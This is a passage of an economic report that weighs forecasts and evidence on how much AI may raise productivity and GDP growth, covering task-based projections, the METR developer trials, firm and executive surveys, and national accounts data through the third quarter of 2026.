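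In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, apply the formula industry by industry. They assume a saving of 30 percent on exposed tasks and consider three paths for adoption, based on the spread of electricity, of computers and the internet, and of mobile phones. They project that AI would add 0.4 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain in the slowest case and 1.3 points in the fastest.

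In *Miracle or Myth* (2024), the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief put AI's contribution to American TFP growth at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Their *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the top figure to 0.9. By then there was also more evidence on savings, and the seven studies reviewed in that paper's *Supplemental Appendix* show an average gain of 37 percent.

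Arnon projects much less, despite doubling Acemoglu's exposed share. He keeps the 23 percent and assumes that adoption will follow the pattern of the personal computer and the internet. In his projection, AI's contribution to annual TFP growth rises from 0.01 points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 points in 2032, then fades as firms run out of new places to use it. AI raises GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

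Stephan Bales, an economist at the German development bank KfW, reports in *The silent wager* (2026) that CBO expects AI to add only 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, leaving GDP 1.0 percent higher by 2036.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises two estimates for Europe. Misch and colleagues at the IMF expect a productivity gain of about 1 percent over five years. Antonin Bergeaud, in a paper for the European Central Bank's 2024 forum, estimated that AI would raise the euro area's TFP by 2.9 percent over ten years.

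A newer approach estimates the savings from how people actually use AI. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that usage data from Anthropic's AI model Claude give 0.7 to 1.8 points a year in the same framework. The low end reflects that speeding up one step of a job helps less when other steps remain slow. For example, a lawyer who drafts twice as fast still has to wait for a court date.

The last column of the table converts each projection into a gain in GDP after ten years. The conversion compounds yearly effects on top of a 2 percent baseline. Where a source gives only a TFP gain, the conversion increases it by half to allow for extra investment.

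| Source | Date | Country | Method | Projected effect of AI | GDP gain after ten years (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | United States | Task formula | TFP up 0.66 percent in ten years | 0.9–1.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Rich countries | Task formula | TFP growth up 0.68 points (0.07–1.24) | 10 (1–19) |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Europe, United States | Past technologies | Productivity growth up 0.8–1.3 points | 8–14 |
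| Goldman Sachs, potential | 2023 | United States | Task automation, wide adoption | Productivity growth up 1.5 points | 16 |
| Goldman Sachs, forecast | 2023 | United States | The same, with slow adoption | GDP growth up 0.1 points in 2027, 0.4 in 2034 | 2 (by 2034) |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | 2025 | United States, Britain | Task formula by industry | Productivity growth up 0.4–1.3 points | 4–14 |
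| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | 2025 | Italy, Japan | Task formula by industry | Productivity growth up 0.2–0.8 points | 2–8 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | 2026 | United States | Task formula by industry | TFP growth up as much as 0.9 points | up to 14 |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | 2025 | United States | Task formula with adoption curve | GDP up 1.5 percent by 2035 | 1.5 |
| CBO | 2026 | United States | Official forecast | GDP growth up 0.1 points | 1 |
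| Claude usage data | 2026 | United States | Task formula | Productivity growth up 0.7–1.8 points | 7–19 |
| Misch and colleagues (IMF) | 2025 | Europe | Task formula | Productivity up 1 percent in five years | 3 (at the same pace) |
| Bergeaud (ECB forum) | 2024 | Euro area | Task formula | TFP up 2.9 percent in ten years | 4 |

None of these projections reaches 21 percent, even after the 2026 revisions, most of which were upward. The highest figures are 19 percent, which would mean American growth of about 3.8 percent a year. Most of the others imply growth between 2.1 and 3.5 percent.

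Two other publications in Cunningham's collection reach 4 to 5 percent growth by making stronger assumptions. In 2024 economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, calculated that AI could make GDP almost 30 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise be, enough for annual growth of about 4.6 percent. They assumed that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points, based partly on Goldman's estimate. But Goldman's figure is for labour productivity, which already includes the effect of extra investment, while the BIS economists treat it as TFP and add investment on top.

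Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek (2023) multiplied a 30 percent productivity gain for office and other cognitive workers by those workers' 60 percent share of the economy. This gives an 18 percent gain over ten years, assuming all such workers benefit within that time. They also assume that faster innovation adds a further percentage point of growth each year, which would bring the total to about 30 percent.

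### Why Europe and Japan come out lower

AI helps most with office work, and some countries do more of it than others. Filippucci and colleagues (2025) find that AI could speed up 50 to 80 percent of tasks in finance, software and professional services, but only 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. The five most exposed industries produce about a quarter of American output and 23 percent of British output. In Germany, Italy and Japan, which have more manufacturing or personal services, the share is around 15 percent.

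Adoption adds to the difference. The OECD economists expect 30 to 60 percent of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany to use AI in their main business by 2034, compared with 15 to 50 percent in France, Italy and Japan. This ranking is partly an assumption, because the projections start from surveys whose questions differ between countries. The economists had no comparable data for Britain and Japan, so they estimated current adoption there from digital infrastructure, skills and industry mix.

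Misch and colleagues calculate that regulation of occupations, AI safety and data privacy could cut Europe's gain by more than 30 percent if it halved AI's usefulness in the work it covers. Bergeaud lowered his estimate for the euro area from 3.5 percent to 2.9 percent after accounting for how well prepared each country is to use AI.

Projected gains are lower for Europe than for the United States only when the method is the same. Bergeaud's figure for the euro area is four times Acemoglu's for the United States, so an economist's choice of inputs matters more than the country. Europe also needs a larger increase in growth to reach 4 to 5 percent a year. If growth without AI is 1 percent a year, GDP would have to be 34 to 47 percent above the baseline after ten years. The OECD's most favourable case for Italy is 8 percent.

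### What the formula misses

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, but the error is minor for changes of the size Acemoglu estimates. He uses 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With that value, an exact calculation gives a TFP gain of 0.69 percent instead of 0.66 percent.

The error is serious when savings are large. Suppose AI cuts costs by 90 percent in tasks that make up 30 percent of GDP. The formula gives a gain of 27 percent, but with the same elasticity the true gain is 58 percent, because the same spending on those tasks now buys ten times as much. Even if those tasks became free, output would only about double, since the remaining tasks would be done no faster than before.

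A bigger weakness is that the inputs measure AI at one point in time. The exposure ratings describe what the language models of 2023 could do, alone or with extra software, and the early trials used tools from the same period. Models have improved a great deal since. Some economists partly allow for this. Arnon assumes that labour cost savings will grow from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades, and Misch and colleagues end their projection after five years because they think the method cannot capture longer-term changes.

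The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have a more basic objection to treating automation as a one-time saving. A cost-conscious firm replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly does not. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. A task that AI takes over in 2027 could therefore still add to growth in 2037.

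The formula also leaves out new products and faster research. Acemoglu accepts that new kinds of work could raise productivity considerably, but he doesn't estimate by how much. He omits scientific breakthroughs because he thought in 2024 that large ones were unlikely within ten years, a judgement that looks less safe now. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research and say their estimate of 0.68 points may be too low as a result. Savings on existing tasks raise the level of GDP but not its long-run growth rate, whereas a permanent increase in the pace of discovery would keep growth higher.

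Acemoglu defends the method because it requires anyone who expects a much larger gain within ten years to say which tasks AI will affect, how many firms will use it for them and how much they will save. So far the evidence on use supports him. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption is growing fast but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity appears small. This is good evidence for a slow start but much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because both the number of firms using AI and what it can do will change after 2026.

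### The inputs that would give 4 to 5 percent

American growth of 4 to 5 percent requires a TFP gain of about 14 to 21 percent over ten years, with extra investment supplying the rest. The tasks in Acemoglu's estimate make up 4.6 percent of GDP, and even if AI did all the human work in them at no cost, TFP would rise by only 2.5 percent. AI would have to affect far more of the economy to produce the required gain, and the table shows some combinations that would be enough. Labour's share of costs is 57 percent in every row except Acemoglu's.

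| Case | Exposed share of GDP (percent) | Share of it where firms use AI (percent) | Saving on labour costs (percent) | TFP gain after ten years (percent) | GDP growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20 | 23 | 27 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel, main case | 60 | 50 | 40 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest inputs | 68 | 80 | 40 | 12.4 | 3.8 |
| Complete adoption | 60 | 100 | 40 | 13.7 | 4.0 |
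| Larger savings | 60 | 80 | 50 | 13.7 | 4.0 |
| Much larger savings | 60 | 80 | 77 | 21 | 5.0 |

These requirements are somewhat too strict. Acemoglu uses a larger capital share, which makes investment respond more strongly. With his figure, Aghion and Bunel's highest inputs give 4.1 percent. The formula also understates the effect of large savings. An exact calculation with an elasticity of 0.5 lowers the necessary saving from 50 to about 43 percent for 4 percent growth, and from 77 to about 61 percent for 5 percent.

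With savings of 43 percent, growth of 4 percent would require firms to use AI for 80 percent of the work it could do, and that work would have to make up well over half the economy. Savings of that size are within the range of the early trials, although those covered only a few kinds of work. Reaching 80 percent adoption would be harder. Arnon finds that 40 to 50 percent of workers were using earlier technologies, such as the personal computer and the internet, ten years after their introduction. In the OECD's fastest case, about 60 percent of American firms use AI in their main business by 2034.

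Larger savings can make up for lower adoption. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool for comparing assumptions, includes an "extreme" scenario by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). In this scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and firms use it for 60 percent of that work, but productivity more than doubles where they use it. This raises annual TFP growth by 2.1 percentage points over the six years to 2030. If investment responded as it usually does, economic growth would reach about 5 percent a year during that period.

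## Experiments and studies of firms using AI

The early trials behind the task-based projections found large gains on the work they covered, but firms as a whole have seen far smaller ones. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia around the turn of 2026, and 89 percent reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. Both findings can be right, because the tasks tested take up only part of the working week and firms don't turn all of the savings into higher output.

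### Early trials

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to send them. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour. Beginners resolved about a third more, while the most experienced agents improved very little. The study was not a true experiment because the company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, but the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting.

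The largest early gain for programmers comes from an experiment with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Participants with Copilot built a small web server 56 percent faster than those without it. The exercise was very basic, and the AI's training data probably included many similar programs. Later trials took place inside companies. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises one that randomly assigned access to Copilot among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm. Developers with access completed 26 percent more tasks on average, but experienced developers who already knew their code gained little or nothing.

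*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports lower, separate estimates for two of these companies, with weekly pull requests increasing by 13 to 22 percent at Microsoft and 8 to 9 percent at Accenture. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and add to the product. Pull requests are easy to count but measure output poorly, since a programmer can split the same work into more of them.

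All these trials used tools from before 2025, which completed a line of code or drafted a reply. By 2026 coding agents could finish some projects that would take a programmer days or weeks.

### The METR trials

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, ran a more careful trial in the first half of 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they needed to do, typically of about two hours each, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, nobody could look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

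The jobs took 19 percent longer with AI, with a statistical uncertainty range of 2 to 39 percent longer. The setting was hard for AI because the programmers knew their code extremely well and their projects were large and had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other kinds of work or to later models. The programmers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time, which is more troubling for the rest of the evidence. Economists who saw the design beforehand had predicted a saving of 39 percent.

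In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part before. The returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, though neither result is clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Many programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did take part withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also deterred some programmers.

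Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own judgement. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the first trial. METR has tentative reasons to think the estimates are too high.

### Agents that do the work themselves

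In early 2026 Microsoft gave its engineers two coding agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, which write and run code with little supervision. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used data on colleagues who never used either agent to estimate how much the engineers who used them in the first week would have done without them. These engineers completed 24 percent more pull requests than estimated, with a range of 15 to 34 percent, and the effect did not clearly fade over four months. Microsoft's engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so this gain came on top of any gain from those.

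The study was not a randomised trial, and engineers who try a new tool in its first week may differ from those who never do. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October 2025 and found no effect, as expected. They acknowledge that a count of pull requests can miss a decline in quality. All three work for Microsoft, which owns Copilot.

There are signs of such a decline elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and failures per pull request had all risen several times faster than output.

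*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI agent that dealt directly with customers of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The trial covered 647 customer service workers and about 680,000 of their chats. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 of the workers supervised an agent that handled routine enquiries, while the rest answered all enquiries themselves. Chats became shorter on average, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem, but they gave much lower ratings to the kind of chat the agent handled.

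A worker could usually take over without harming the service when the AI agent got stuck on a technical problem. If the customer was already annoyed, the takeover often came too late to help, and workers also put less effort into those chats. Alibaba paid workers by the number of routine chats, regardless of who resolved them, which may have given workers little reason to step in early. The workers' other chats improved because they had more attention to give them.

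Fewer than 10 percent of all chats were routine enough for the agent, so people would have had to handle the rest even if it had made no mistakes. A current model could probably handle more. Neither the Microsoft study nor the Alibaba trial shows whether the company later sold more or employed fewer people.

### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to reach executives who normally ignore surveys. They asked how AI had changed sales per employee over the past three years and what the executives expected for the next three.

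| Country | Firms using AI (percent) | Firms reporting no effect on productivity (percent) | Average effect over past three years (percent) | Expected effect over next three years (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78 | 91 | 0.2–0.3 | 2.3 |
| United Kingdom | 71 | 89 | 0.2–0.3 | 1.9 |
| Germany | 65 | 91 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.9 |
| Australia | 59 | 79 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All four | 69 | 89 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

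The averages are rough because executives chose between broad categories, and the economists counted any gain above 5 percent as 7.5 percent. If one firm in a hundred had gained 50 percent, the average effect so far would be about 0.4 percentage points higher. The effect is small partly because use was light. The executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week.

The executives expect larger gains over the next three years, but these would still add less than half a point a year to productivity growth overall and about three quarters of a point in the United States. The effect on GDP would be smaller because they also expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent. They expect AI to raise output by only 0.8 percent over the three years, or less than 0.3 points a year. Raising American growth to 4 percent would take about two extra points every year.

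These executives answered before coding agents had spread widely, and their views are changing. Between early 2025 and the turn of 2026, the gain that British executives expected over three years rose from 1.5 to 1.9 percent. They forecast their own sales well a year ahead, but predicting the effects of a new technology is much harder.

### Comparing adopters with similar firms

Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were more likely to use AI, even after accounting for differences in size, pay and industry. It is unclear whether AI caused the faster productivity growth, because well-run firms grow faster and also tend to adopt new technology sooner.

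Danish records show how misleading such comparisons can be. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including software development, teaching and customer support. Those who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned 9 percent more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but the entire gap predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

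The two economists therefore compared how users' and non-users' earnings and hours had changed since then. After two years, the changes were similar, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day saw no difference in pay. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed people at much the same rate as others.

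Productivity may still have risen, since a firm can produce more with the same staff at the same pay. Humlum and Vestergaard could not measure output because the Danish company accounts available to them ended in 2022. Their data on workers show that two years of rapid adoption had not yet changed how much labour firms used or what they paid for it, but these data stop in December 2024, before the spread of agents.

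### From a task to a firm

Suppose AI cuts the time needed for certain tasks by 30 percent, and those tasks take up 15 percent of the working week. The worker then saves 0.30 × 0.15, or 4.5 percent, of working hours. In a 40-hour week, that is 1.8 of the six hours the tasks used to take. The table continues the example with illustrative round numbers.

| Step | Assumption | Saving left (hours a week) | Share of working time (percent) |
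|---|---|---|---|
| Faster work on the tasks | 30 percent of six hours | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Checking and rework | Takes back a third | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Freed time not reused | A quarter goes unused | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Slow steps elsewhere | A third of the extra work has to wait | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Learning and reorganising | Takes 0.2 hours | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If half of a firm's staff do this kind of work, the firm gains about 0.5 percent. Each step can be larger or smaller in practice, and some of the evidence helps to estimate its size.

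Checking is a substantial part of the new work that chatbots create. Thirty-five percent of the tasks that Danish workers described taking on because of chatbots involved checking AI's output or making sure its use followed the rules. Some of the extra work falls on people who don't use AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly from dealing with pupils who had used them. Trials that time a task from start to finish include the worker's own checking but usually leave out extra work for colleagues.

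Workers seem to waste little of the time AI saves them. In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they spent it on breaks or leisure. But the other tasks may be worth less to the firm, and a worker who saves ten minutes at a time may not be able to do much with that.

When AI speeds up one task, slow steps elsewhere in the process can cancel most of the gain. If a software feature takes ten days from request to release and programming takes three of them, doubling programming speed shortens the whole process by only 15 percent. If programmers then submit twice as many changes to the same number of reviewers, the queue for review grows, and even that gain may disappear. A firm can hire more reviewers or let AI do some of the reviewing, but this takes time and money.

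Reorganising takes effort at first but makes AI more useful. Where Danish employers did nothing about chatbots, 41 percent of workers had tried them at work and 7 percent used them daily. Where employers encouraged their use, bought a company version and trained staff, 93 percent had tried them and 28 percent used them daily. About a quarter of the new tasks that workers described consisted of fitting AI into the firm's way of working. Much of that effort is temporary, so firms may see more of the gain later.

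Time savings can also understate the benefit, because people shift towards work that AI speeds up. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day. If AI doubles the speed of writing pull requests, the same work takes six hours, a productivity gain of 33 percent. But the engineer can now write four documents and eight pull requests in eight hours, which would once have taken 12, a gain of 50 percent. The true increase in value lies between the two, because the engineer did not find the extra pull requests worth writing when each took twice as long.

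The gap between estimated time savings and the real gain becomes very wide when AI makes something almost free, because people then ask for things they would never have paid for. METR (2026) and the research group Epoch AI therefore treat time savings estimated from the output of coding agents as an upper limit on the real gain.

The same problem affects estimates from chatbot usage. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) calculated that Claude could raise American productivity by about 17 percent, because people use it for about 11 percent of work, weighted by wages, and it cuts the time needed by 80 percent. METR objects that people ask Claude to do the parts of a job where it saves the most time. Someone who translates a paragraph five times faster with Claude might not translate every document five times faster, but the calculation applies the saving to the whole category of work.

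If the extra growth came only from savings in working time, the American economy could grow 4 to 5 percent a year for ten years only if net savings reached 17 to 25 percent of all hours worked and investment kept pace. If AI saved 30 percent of the time on each affected task and none of that saving were lost, those tasks would have to fill 58 to 85 percent of the working week. Alternatively, AI would have to take over whole tasks and reduce the human time they need to almost nothing.

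### Prices, competitors and new businesses

A comparison between firms that use AI and firms that don't cannot detect anything that affects both. Suppose a law firm uses AI to win clients from a rival and the total amount of legal work stays the same. The firm's output per lawyer rises and the rival's falls, so AI appears to have a large effect even though the economy produces no more.

Competition can also hide a productivity gain. If AI saves every law firm time and competition forces them all to cut their fees, revenue per lawyer may hardly change. Clients get the same advice for less money, and this gain counts towards real GDP if statisticians measure the fall in fees correctly. But an executive who thinks of productivity as revenue per employee could report no effect.

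Humlum and Vestergaard argue that AI's effects on non-adopters were still small in Denmark at the end of 2024. Almost no non-users thought AI had changed their pay, and the 11 occupations studied kept a stable share of about 20 percent of the country's hours and earnings. This evidence covers the labour market but not prices or profits.

Sales per employee also don't account for spending on AI. A firm that replaces workers with AI services sells more per employee even if its total costs don't fall. This spending can be large. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report in *Fortune* that the heaviest user at Meta used enough AI in 30 days to cost the company more than $1.4 million at list prices.

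Nearly all of this evidence leaves out new businesses, because the surveys cover existing firms and the trials take place inside established companies. A firm founded around AI has no old routines to reorganise and may need far fewer people from the start. Yotzov and colleagues point out that Americans have started businesses at a much higher rate since 2021 than before the pandemic, and that the rate has risen further since early 2025. The increase began before ChatGPT existed, so AI can explain only part of it.

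## What national statistics show so far

National statistics cover every business, including the start-ups and AI developers that company surveys miss. In the United States, they show a quarter of fast growth in the summer of 2026 and several years of higher productivity growth than in the 2010s. They contain little evidence so far that AI use is the reason.

### Growth in the third quarter of 2026

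American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That rate is within the range that would stabilise American debt, but it covers only three months. GDP rose about 1.06 percent from the previous quarter, and four quarters of such growth would compound to 4.3 percent.

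Such runs are rare. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports annual rates of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. Over the whole year to the third quarter of 2026, GDP grew by 2.3 percent. One quarter is a fortieth of a decade, so growing at an annual rate of 4.3 percent instead of 1.8 percent for one quarter raises the ten-year average by 0.06 percentage points. Early estimates are also unreliable, and BEA's first figure for the 4.3 percent quarter was 3.4 percent.

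Output per hour in American business outside farming was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). BLS raised this from its first estimate of 2.1 percent, published in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, after BEA revised GDP. Growth in the quarter alone was 4.9 percent at an annual rate, the highest since the third quarter of 2020, when the economy was reopening after the first pandemic lockdowns. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year, clearly faster than the 1.5 percent of 2007 to 2019 but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

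The same release shows productivity rising much faster, by 5.0 percent over the year, at nonfinancial corporations, which produce most of American business output. Statisticians estimate these companies' output from their incomes, including profits, and profits per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent. If both the 5.0 percent and the 2.4 percent for business as a whole were right, productivity in finance and unincorporated firms would have had to fall. It is too early to treat the 5.0 percent as a new trend.

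Europe is growing more slowly. Euro-area GDP rose by 0.4 percent in the third quarter, an annual rate of about 1.6 percent, and was 1.3 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026). Hours worked rose by 0.5 percent over the year, so output per hour grew by about 0.8 percent. Ireland produces a little under 4 percent of the area's output but accounted for roughly half of the quarter's growth, because its GDP jumped by 5.9 percent. Irish GDP swings with the accounts of multinational companies and had fallen by 7.8 percent in the first quarter. Eurostat's earlier estimates, in *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area* (2026), show that Spain grew by 2.7 percent over the year, Germany by 1.2 percent and Italy by 0.8 percent, while France shrank slightly.

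The table compares these rates with the productivity growth needed for GDP to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year. If hours worked grow by 0.3 percent a year, productivity must grow by 3.7 to 4.7 percent. The British figure is the official estimate after the September 2026 revision.

| Economy | Period | Growth of output per hour (percent a year) | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, nonfarm business | Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 | 1.3–2.3 |
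| United States, nonfarm business | End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 | 1.4–2.4 |
| Euro area | Year to third quarter of 2026 | 0.8 | 2.9–3.9 |
| United Kingdom | 2010–2024 | 1.0 | 2.7–3.7 |

The American shortfall is probably a few tenths of a point larger for the whole economy than for nonfarm business. GDP grew by 2.3 percent over the year, while nonfarm business output grew by 2.6 percent.

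### Data centres in the national accounts

Building a data centre raises GDP immediately, because the national accounts count investment as output. The data centre raises GDP again later if it makes other firms more productive. Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, made this distinction in November 2026 (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). He said the build-out was currently pushing up demand and inflation, and gave no date for the productivity gains.

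The accounts add up spending and then subtract imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports.

If a company spends $100 million on servers assembled in Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and American GDP does not change. Only the domestic parts of the project, such as the building, the electrical work and the software, add to GDP.

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, economists at the Bank of Italy, did this subtraction for the first three quarters of 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). They used investment in computers, related equipment and software, a broader category than AI, because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI. The table shows annualised growth rates and the GDP estimates available at the time.

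| Quarter | Growth in technology investment (percent) | Contribution to GDP growth after imports (points) | GDP growth (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 36 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5 | 0.2 | 4.3 |

The contribution in the first quarter was more than one percentage point before subtracting imports. Carpinelli and colleagues put the net contribution at around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures give about 15 percent. Consumer spending contributed more in every quarter. Much larger claims circulated at the time, including the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that information equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the increase in demand in the first half of 2025. His figure includes spending on imports.

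The build-out continued to add to growth in 2026, but the amount is harder to estimate. Three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), extended a similar calculation to the first quarter of 2026 in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They found that software, computers, data centres and power facilities contributed meaningfully to growth, but the net effect varied a lot because imports offset much of the investment in some quarters. BEA revised third-quarter growth upwards, partly because business investment was stronger than first estimated, and Brown attributes the extra investment to AI and software. Private consumption and fixed investment together grew at a 5.8 percent rate, much faster than GDP, while exports fell and imports rose faster than in the spring.

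Technology investment was about 4 percent of GDP in 2025. If it grew by 25 percent in a year and half of the increase was spent on imports, it would add roughly 0.5 percentage points to GDP growth. With the same import share, growth of 50 percent would add roughly one point.

This boost lasts only as long as investment keeps rising. If companies spend the same amount on data centres next year as this year, that spending adds nothing to growth, however large it is. To raise American growth from 2 to 4 percent for ten years through construction alone, annual spending on American-made AI investment would have to be higher by almost 18 percent of GDP by the tenth year. Long before that, builders would run short of workers and electricity, and the extra demand would raise prices more than output.

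Finished data centres also add to GDP by selling computing. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, rents for $6.6 to $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million a year to run. At those prices it pays for itself within a year, so they expect sales of computing to add about as much to GDP as the investment did. That depends on data centres renting out all their capacity at current prices, and on who the customers are. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption and adds to GDP directly, whereas a law firm's is a business cost and adds to GDP only if the firm produces more with it.

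### How many firms and workers use AI

Estimates of AI use in the United States range from 18 to 78 percent, mostly because they count different things. TechInformed, a trade publication, summarises a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys. The Census Bureau found that about 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025. In a survey of workers in November 2025, 41 percent used generative AI in their jobs. A survey of executives implies that 78 percent of the labour force works for a firm that has adopted AI in some form.

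Most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* reports that about 30 percent of businesses with more than 250 employees said in the Census survey that they used AI. Some surveys count a firm as an adopter even if only one department has bought a few licences.

AI use is growing quickly. The share of workers using it rose from 31 to 41 percent in a year. Growth among firms is harder to track because the Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025. Before the change, adoption had risen by 68 percent, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September, according to Gowder, who writes for the American innovation group SSTI. Those figures imply a rise from just under 6 percent to just under 10 percent of firms, so part of the later increase to 18 percent must come from the new method.

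None of these figures measures how much work people do with AI. *AI, Productivity, and Work*, a summary of a survey of American executives, describes adoption as widespread but shallow. Most adopters rent AI from outside providers and invest little themselves. The executives reported larger productivity gains than their firms' own figures showed.

### Is AI behind the pickup in productivity?

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that were at work before generative AI spread. They did most of the analysis by June, so it leaves out the strong third quarter. The views are their own, not the Federal Reserve's.

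Carollo and colleagues find much clearer effects elsewhere. Investment in data centres has surged, and the developers of AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Demand from data centres has made memory chips more expensive, and software prices have risen too, perhaps because products now include AI features. These price rises were large enough to increase overall inflation. In the labour market, they see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but little effect in the overall figures.

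They think AI is probably a general-purpose technology, like electricity, because it is spreading widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. They expect large and lasting productivity gains, most of them still to come.

The timing supports their view of the pickup. Productivity growth since the end of 2019 has been 0.8 points a year faster than in the previous business cycle, but nearly three of those years came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, dates the rise above the pre-pandemic trend to late 2022, which would fit AI better. But in September 2024, almost two years later, fewer than 6 percent of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI. Defenders of the AI explanation could reply that workers adopted it before their employers did, since about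 three in ten were using generative AI at work by November 2024.

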